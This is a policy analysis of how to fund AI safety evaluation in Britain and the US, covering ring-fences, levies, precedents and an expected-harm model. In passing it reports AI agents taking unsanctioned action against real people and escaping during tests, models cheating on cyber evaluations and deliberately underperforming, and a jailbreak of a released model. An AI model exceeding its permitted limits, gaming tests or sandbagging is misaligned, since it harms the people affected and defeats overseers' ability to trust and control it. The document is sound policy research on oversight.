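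Funding set as a share of the research budget also rises and falls with that budget, regardless of how much there is to test. A third of UKRI's annual AI spending, for example, would grow from £81 million to £175 million by 2029–30, even if the number of dangerous models stayed the same. The one-third proposal is more useful as a demand on companies, which decide how many of their researchers work on safety, than as a way to set a testing centre's budget.

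### The human genome set-aside

The best-known precedent for reserving a share of a research budget comes from the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of the genome office at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that some of the project's money would pay for research on its ethical and social effects. People feared that insurers and employers would reject those with inherited risks. NIH first reserved about 3% of its genome budget and soon raised the share to 5%. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American funder, reserved about 3%. The research became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

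Congress wrote Watson's promise into law in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which required the director of the genome centre to make "not less than 5 percent" of its research money available for ELSI. The director could spend less if he certified to Congress that too few of the proposals on ethical issues had passed scientific review. This was a strong rule by the standards of AI budgets because it bound the agency, the sum grew with the genome budget, and the director had to explain any shortfall.

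The NIH programme spent more than $300 million over its first quarter-century and created an academic field with its own careers and research centres. Researchers studied how to offer people tests for cystic fibrosis genes and how families reacted to news of an inherited cancer risk. In 1997 a task force that the programme had helped set up called for closer federal oversight of genetic tests, and the government then appointed an advisory committee on the subject. ELSI advisers also helped write recommendations against genetic discrimination by health insurers. Congress included some protection in a 1996 law and passed the broader Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008.

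Critics thought so much scholarship should have had more effect on policy. A House committee complained in 1992 that ELSI had no good way to turn research into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's outside working group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over the group's resources and independence, and the agencies dissolved it the next year. The 2008 act came 18 years after the programme began and does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Patients' groups and NIH's leaders had also lobbied for the act, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

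In its defence, ELSI mostly gave grants to academics, who produced the books and papers that such grants usually pay for. The set-aside guaranteed the money, but nobody had to use the results. It also left the genome centre in charge of research into the problems that genome research might cause. A set-aside for AI evaluation could fail in the same way if it paid for papers about testing but no ministry or developer had to respond to test results.

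The genome percentage does not transfer well to AI either. In the United States, 5% of civilian AI research would be about $165 million a year, more than the top estimate for running CAISI+. In Britain, 5% of UKRI's direct AI spending would average £20 million a year, a third of what AISI already receives.

### Weighing the expected harm

A government could instead ask how much harm the spending would prevent. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a programme costing C lowers its probability by Δp, the programme pays for itself when

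Δp × L ≥ C

Break-even analysis finds the smallest Δp that would justify a programme's cost. The research organisation RAND has applied it to a $10 billion national programme. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the programme has to save an average of 1,000 lives to break even. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, the programme has to lower its probability by three in a million. If the catastrophe is a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion, the programme has to lower its probability by ten percentage points.

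This method is appealing because nobody has to estimate the total risk. But a break-even figure of three in a million can be too persuasive, because a test prevents harm only if it reveals a danger that the developer had missed, someone acts on it, and the action works. Suppose each step has a one in ten chance, so that testing prevents one catastrophe in a thousand. Spending $100 million a year for ten years would then have an expected benefit of $34 billion if the risk of extinction is 1%, but only $10 million if the threat is a 10% risk of the $100 billion cyberattack. The case for a large budget therefore depends on there being a risk of extreme catastrophes or many smaller ones, or on tests changing decisions more often than assumed here.

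Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, goes further and calculates the best amount. The paper compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In its model, a typical person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

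Here u is the benefit from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, and βV is the value today of life after that. Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk over ten years, half of it removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Life is worth $10 million per person, and future generations count for nothing.

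With those inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. The result depends heavily on the initial risk. Halving it to 0.5% lowers optimal spending to 8.3%. Solving the same equation with a risk of 0.3% gives 2.7%, and below about 0.24% optimal spending is zero.

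The baseline result is also inconsistent with its own inputs. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to measure income in decades but the value of life in years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold. With both in the same units, optimal spending at the baseline is zero, and the risk above which spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP. A 5% risk is still plausible for anyone who trusts the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, where the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

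A result from information security supports the same conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 finding by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The limit also holds for the risk curve that Jones uses, if we count only the part of the loss that spending could remove. In his baseline, that part is worth $50,000 per person, so the limit is about $18,400 over the decade, or 2.2% of GDP a year, however effective the spending is.

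Jones repeats in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. In an article from Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, he argues that even a 1% risk warrants "economically large and meaningful" action. With consistent units and his other baseline inputs, that argument holds only if spending is more effective than he assumes. Spending a year's GDP would have to remove more than 80% of the removable risk.

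*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives a still higher figure. It finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even if the risk is at the low end of expert estimates. But the paper assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, so the figure measures the value of complete safety, which no testing programme can provide.

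The economist Danial Lashkari raised a more basic problem in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides on Jones's paper. People knew what they were paying for during the pandemic, but it is unclear what spending on AI risk would achieve. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast or in what way companies develop AI, so society would give up some progress as well as money. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change mitigation at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

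One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 3,000 times Obernolte's estimate for CAISI and more than any testing centre could spend. These models can support spending something on AI risk, but they cannot help Congress choose between $28 million and $100 million for evaluation. Estimates of what each evaluation task costs can help with that choice. Even a low funding floor captures much of the benefit of a high one, so Congress could reserve about $26 million for a basic testing centre and decide each year how far to go towards the $62 million or more that a full programme would need. In Britain, AISI's £60 million a year, or about $80 million, is close to the American estimate for an equipped centre, so a floor there would mainly guard against cuts.

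### General taxation and voluntary money

Taxpayers currently fund AISI and CAISI, as they fund many other public goods. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that philanthropists have tried to fill the gap left by the market, but with limited money and scope. With tax funding, evaluators can test foreign models, and models that anyone can download, without collecting money from their makers, and no developer can threaten to stop paying.

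The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST's leaders could find money for CAISI in the agency's main research account, about 70% of which the institute considers flexible. That money would come from other laboratories, so evaluation would still compete with research. The Federation of American Scientists prefers new appropriations with their own budget line, and a GAO review after three years.

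Both groups also suggest a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept gifts from companies and philanthropists to support CAISI's work. The Institute for Progress wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships, with appropriations still covering the core work. Gifts would suit small extras, but relying on them as a main source of income would let donors decide which tests CAISI could afford. An AI company, for example, might prefer to sponsor a study of Chinese models rather than a study of its own models.

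Making developers pay for evaluation avoids competition with research budgets, and seems fair because their products create the need for testing. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. However, ministers can cut existing taxpayer funding once income from a charge arrives.

### The proposed Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary pool to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company with $19 billion to $100 billion in such spending would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five such companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million, about as much as the various designs for CAISI would cost.

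The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid what happened at Enron, the energy company whose auditor also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. They would have an independent nonprofit run the fund and would rotate assessors who work with a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

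This money would be separate from public research budgets, and pooling it would weaken the link between each company and its assessor. But the fund would still depend on the companies as a group. Because contributions are voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop contributing, and the nonprofit would know that. The fund's income would also fall whenever companies built fewer data centres. Some developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, so a charge on capital spending could miss them unless the rules counted what they rent. The fund would pay private assessors, so it would not help AISI or CAISI unless it could also give them grants.

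### Drug and reactor fees

Drug companies have paid for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review work since 1992. In fiscal 2026, a company submitting a new drug with clinical data paid a fee of about $4.7 million. The money goes to the drug programme and cannot pay for other research. To keep the fees from replacing tax funding, the law lets the agency collect them only if Congress keeps that funding above a minimum that rises with inflation. With the extra reviewers the fees funded, the agency cut typical review times by about half during the 1990s.

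In return for the fees, the companies got a regular chance to bargain over how the agency works. The law behind the fees lasts five years at a time, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, mainly deadlines for decisions. For the first ten years, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals, than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed their data. The present law expires in September 2027, and if Congress missed a renewal, many reviewers' jobs would be at risk.

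American nuclear operators have less say over their regulator's funding. Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most of its budget from licence holders since 1990, and nearly all of it, excluding certain activities, since fiscal 2021. The annual fee for an operating reactor is more than $5 million, and companies also pay by the hour for reviews of their applications. The fees go to the Treasury and Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, so a company cannot punish the regulator by withholding money.

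Operators can still lobby for lower fees. The 2019 law that set the present rules also capped the annual fee for each reactor and limited the NRC's administrative costs. When reactors close, the remaining operators may have to cover more of the fixed costs, which gives them another reason to press for cuts. Fees also did not protect the NRC's research budget, which kept falling after Congress raised the fees in 1990.

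### Europe's supervisory fee and the court case

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the European Commission an annual fee for their own supervision. The total must match the Commission's estimated costs, which were about €45 million for the first year. The Commission divides it largely by number of users, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit.

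The fee is separate from research money, and payers do not negotiate it. But the cap means that a company with no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable companies make up the difference. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had put its method of counting users in those individual decisions instead of in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule. The court did not reject the idea of a fee, and it left the existing charges in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected its procedure.

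A similar cap would work badly for AI because the companies that need the most testing could pay the least. Several leading developers have lost money for years while building the most capable models.

| Source of money | Separate from research budgets? | Stable? | Free of the payer's influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | No | Only as far as ministers and legislators allow | Free of developers, but not of the government |
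| NIST Foundation (proposed) | Yes | No, depends on gifts | No, donors choose what to support |
| Assessment Fund (proposed) | Yes | No, companies can leave | Partly, since the fund chooses assessors |
| US drug review fees | Yes | For five years at a time | No, industry negotiates the goals |
| US nuclear licence fees | Mostly | Yes, while reactors operate and Congress approves the budget | Partly, since operators lobby over the total |
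| EU supervisory fee | Yes | Yearly recalculation, with a risk of lawsuits | Mostly, though payers can sue |

### A levy for AI evaluation

Charging a fee for each test, like those charged for drug reviews, would be a mistake while testing is voluntary. A fee of $4.7 million per model would raise about $56 million a year if CAISI tested 12 models, but a developer could avoid it by not submitting its model. A compulsory annual charge would be the same whether or not the company cooperated. The legislature could base the charge on the computing power a company owns or rents for AI, so that it would also cover developers without profits or data centres.

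The European case is a reason to put the method of calculation in the law itself. The drug law's minimum tax contribution is a useful safeguard against displacement, but its five-yearly negotiations should be left out. Taxes would still have to pay for tests of foreign models and of models from developers too small to charge.

An AI levy would be vulnerable because few companies would pay it. If five companies each paid a flat $20 million and two of them merged, the levy would raise $80 million instead of $100 million. Charging in proportion to computing power would avoid that loss, but the merged company would then provide 40% of the evaluator's income. The levy could fund a reserve worth a year's running costs, so that the evaluator could keep its staff if a large payer went bankrupt or withheld its payment during a lawsuit.

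## What a protected evaluation budget leaves uncovered

A protected budget can pay for an evaluator to find out that a model is dangerous, but nobody is safer until someone repairs the model, delays it or warns the people it could hurt. Other organisations pay for most of that work, and some of it depends on legal powers that funding cannot provide. The table covers the stages from the evaluator's request for a model to the response after an attack.

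| Step | Does an evaluation budget pay? | Who else pays or decides? | What fails if nobody does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Only for staff and secure computers | The developer and its home government | Evaluators test older models |
| Test | Yes | Developers, private testing firms | Only the developer can know of the danger |
| Publication | Yes, if ministers allow it | Developers, outside researchers | Likely victims do not know to protect themselves |
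| Fix | Only for advice | The developer | The weakness remains |
| Decision on release | No | The developer, or a government with legal power | The model goes on sale by default |
| Monitoring after release | Only for research on methods | The developer | Misuse continues unnoticed |
| Response to incidents | Only for accidents in the evaluator's own tests | Cyber agencies and the victims | Damage spreads |

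### Access and the cost of accidents

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the company had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

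AISI kept some access to frontier models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. He credited talks with the White House. The Treasury announced AISI's extra £120 million 12 days later, so the new money did not restore the access. If the dispute had lasted longer, a ring-fence would have kept paying a full team to test whatever older or freely downloadable models it could get.

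Once the AI Security Institute has a model, its budget has to cover accidents as well as tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took what the institute calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what an agent had left there and notify the affected users. It then tightened the rules on internet access during tests and added monitoring to detect agents that exceed their permitted limits. A protected testing budget should cover such costs, because an evaluator that spends too little on containment may cause the kind of harm it is testing for.

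### A release that went ahead

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards. AISI had tested both models before the launch. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate a week later, in which one member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member asked the government to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models and said the government had advised companies on their defences. She did not confirm the findings or offer to give AISI the power.

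Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the launch, and the others may have been too minor to justify a delay. But AISI could not have stopped the release even if it had thought the weaknesses serious. More money might have helped AISI find them sooner, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to go ahead with the release.

The US government used its export control powers on 12 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, or a way around a safeguard, that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models gave attackers just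 as much help.

Anthropic then worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreaks, and restored access on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. If the Lords member was right, AISI had warned of weaknesses before the launch, but the repair followed an order under export law. A developer also has to be able to make the repair. An AISI study of downloadable protein models found that removing dangerous material from the training data worked well, but that the protection might not survive further training. A developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

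British ministers have so far declined to give AISI regulatory powers. When asked in October 2025 whether they planned to, Lloyd (2025) described the institute's research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*). The government's October 2026 plans include possible changes to a cyber security bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

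A law letting AISI block a model's release would have drawbacks. It would also have to compel access, or developers might stop sharing their models. A British order would not prevent a release in America. AISI would need lawyers, inspectors and an appeals process, and its scientists might lose the informal contact with developers that helps them understand a new model. Without such a law, though, the developer makes the final decision about release when it has the most to gain from going ahead.

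After a release, the developer is also best placed to notice misuse, because it can see how customers use its model. Anthropic reportedly agreed in June to look for security risks and tell the US government about malicious activity. AISI pays for some research that helps with this, such as analysing 177,000 tools used by AI agents to learn what people do with them, and attacking AI companies' internal monitoring systems to find their weak points. AISI does not monitor those companies' customers. British ministers are considering a duty to report serious incidents, but Polo warned that it might apply only to the operators of essential services. Those operators are the likely victims, and a hospital under attack may not know which company's model is involved.

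### Paying for the response

The October 2026 Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. No company has yet faced a penalty for failing to contain its agents. The government is concerned that serious incidents could unfold faster than existing emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

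Most of the Budget's other AI security money is for defence. HM Treasury set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. A £165 million biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. AISI can warn that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but its budget does not pay for vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, so it will depend partly on companies whose products AISI tests.

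techUK's total for AI security leaves out the agentic unit. Including it brings the total to £455 million, of which AISI gets 26%. The government was evidently willing to fund the later steps in the same Budget as the tests, at least in a year when it was adding money.

### Research on making models safer

The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for mitigation research, began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those 60 share the full £27 million, the average grant is about £450,000.

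One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system with one main part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. In another project, economists from Yale and MIT are studying how the rules and incentives around an AI system might affect its behaviour. Neither project measures how dangerous a particular model is, so a budget reserved strictly for evaluation would exclude both.

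In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. This year's smaller budget or the July reorganisation may have played a part, or staff may have had enough work supervising 60 new projects. Whatever the reason, AISI could skip a round without dismissing anyone or breaking a contract, which makes grants easy to cut.

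### Evaluators outside government

Universities, nonprofits and private firms also test AI models. They can repeat a government's tests or try methods that a ministry would find too risky. Many rely on AI companies for income, which gives them a reason to keep those companies happy. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that public bodies develop tests that require secret information, or for which both companies and outside firms have poor incentives. For other tests, they see advantages in public grants, which would encourage more organisations to enter the field and check one another's results. However, grants would give government less control over quality.

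There is little public money for this. AISI's Challenge Fund offered outside researchers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The grants also covered security research other than evaluation, and applications closed in August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). A separate fund, created in 2023 by AI developers and philanthropists, has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It has paid for tests of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks and other tasks that could cause large-scale harm, but some of its donors develop the models such tests examine. The proposed Assessment Fund would be far larger, but it too would depend on voluntary payments from developers.

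The October Budget does little to close this gap. The government plans to develop an industry of independent AI assurance firms, but techUK, which is helping to deliver the plan, points out that it has no dedicated funding line. Such firms can compete for government research contracts, but the contract scheme also covers healthcare.

Funding alone would not make outside testing safe. According to TechRadar, the testing firm Irregular was evaluating the agents when they escaped in several of the 2026 incidents. That does not show that Irregular was at fault, but it is a reason to pair grants with accreditation, which Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend. An accrediting body could inspect a firm's security before the firm received a dangerous model.

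### Measurement and jobs

Researchers in basic measurement science study whether a test score means what evaluators think it means. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that cheats can score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure. A model may also do badly on purpose, and AISI has run an experiment comparing ten ways to detect this. Other researchers at AISI have built a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which saves computing power.

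AISI's budget pays for some measurement science but reserves no share for it. When a developer offers early access to a new model for a few weeks, managers have good reason to move staff from studying test reliability to running the tests. A target for the number of published reports, like the one in NIST's budget request, adds to the pressure. If managers keep postponing the reliability work, the institute could produce more scores each year while knowing less about what they mean.

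Effects on employment are even further from safety evaluation, because they depend on how thousands of firms use AI, and a model could pass every safety test and still put many people out of work. The previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced the AI Economics Institute in March 2026, and it will monitor productivity and jobs, according to LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’*. The October Budget gave it another £23 million over three years, or about £7.7 million a year. AISI has also done a little work in this area, including a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

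### Harms outside AISI's remit

When AISI changed its name in February 2025, the science secretary wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). It would also study whether models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which he left to other programmes in his department, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

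Kyle did not forbid AISI to work on related subjects, and it has since studied whether chatbots mislead voters and whether models flatter their users. But a ring-fence that reserved money for "the work of the AI Security Institute" would not protect tests of whether a recruitment system rejects women or a benefits system wrongly flags disabled people. Kyle's letter gives no budget for the programmes that were to handle such problems. Those programmes belonged to DSIT, which no longer exists in that form, so somebody has to make sure that another part of government took them over.

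Excluding these harms lets AISI hire specialists in a few dangerous subjects, and equality and data protection regulators already have legal powers that AISI lacks. If a legislature ring-fences funding for a broader definition of safety evaluation, it will have to pay for more staff or have the same people cover more subjects.

### How protection can widen the gaps

A ring-fence pushes cuts onto whatever lies outside it. If it covers a share p of a budget, and the whole budget falls by a fraction c, then

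cut to the unprotected part = c / (1 − p)

Suppose that, before this year's £6 million cut, testing had taken £40 million of AISI's £66 million budget and a ring-fence had protected all £40 million. The whole cut would have come out of the remaining £26 million, shrinking it by 23% instead of the 9% it would have lost if the cut had been spread evenly. Alignment grants and basic measurement would have been among the candidates for cuts, much as laboratory buildings were when Britain protected other science spending in 2010.

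Ministers could also cite a testing budget protected by statute instead of saying who would shut down a dangerous AI system. In early 2026 an MP asked how the government defined loss of control over AI, and whether departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that experts took the possibility seriously, then cited AISI's research and the Alignment Project's £27 million. He did not give a definition or say whether departments shared one.

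The budgets of 2025 and 2026 contain no evidence that protecting AI evaluation has widened any of these gaps, which is unsurprising because neither AISI nor CAISI had a ring-fence. The closest British example is the Alignment Project's missing round, but nobody has linked it to protection for testing. In America, NIST's plan to spare CAISI's programme from this year's laboratory cuts is an example of protecting evaluation while other work is cut, but there is no sign that AI safety research was part of that other work. Narayan's answer also came without a ring-fence, so protection does not cause ministers to answer that way, though it might make such answers easier to give.

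The government already describes some of its money for AI adoption as ring-fenced. In June 2026, DSIT promised to reserve £53 million for new adoption and innovation programmes, but *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, which announced the money, did not explain what would enforce the promise. If the government keeps it, unprotected safety work will be more exposed to cuts when departments look for savings.

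### One wide ring-fence or several narrow ones

A government could protect the neighbouring work as well, by widening the ring-fence around evaluation or by giving each activity its own. Recent British announcements provide a rough idea of the money involved:

| Work | Sum announced | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | Not stated |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not stated |
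| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Not stated |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million on top of earlier funding | Three years |
| Basic measurement science | No separate sum | – |

These sums total £95 million. If they all covered three years, they would cost about £32 million a year, and a ring-fence that included AISI's basic £60 million would need to be £92 million. That is an upper estimate of the public cost, because private donors paid for part of the Alignment Project and some of the grants may already be in AISI's budget. If the extra £32 million came from UKRI, it would be about 0.3% of UKRI's annual budget.

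One wide ring-fence would let managers move money as needs changed, for example from grants to incident response after a serious attack. But testing would again have to compete for funding, this time with other safety work. A minister could halve AISI's tests, spend the savings on cyber defence and still comply with the rule. A wide definition would also make it easier to relabel other spending as safety work.

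Separate ring-fences would prevent that and let Parliament see what each activity received. But each would need its own definition and audit, and one activity could have unused money while another ran short. If the agentic unit received £13 million a year and needed only half of it in a quiet year, the unused £6.5 million would be more than the whole Challenge Fund. In a bad year, the unit might run out while money for alignment grants went unspent for lack of applicants. British physicists had a similar problem when UKRI's AI budget was growing but they could not use it.

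Whether these activities should share a protected budget or have separate ones depends partly on who does the work. Tests, measurement science and grants to outside evaluators use many of the same people, so they could share one protected budget with a minimum for testing. If AISI had £60 million for all three and had to spend at least £40 million on tests, its director could still move the other £20 million among them. Incident response and research on jobs need different staff and report to different parts of government, so separate budgets suit them better. Alignment grants probably need their own budget too, even though AISI runs them, because a grant round is so easy to postpone.
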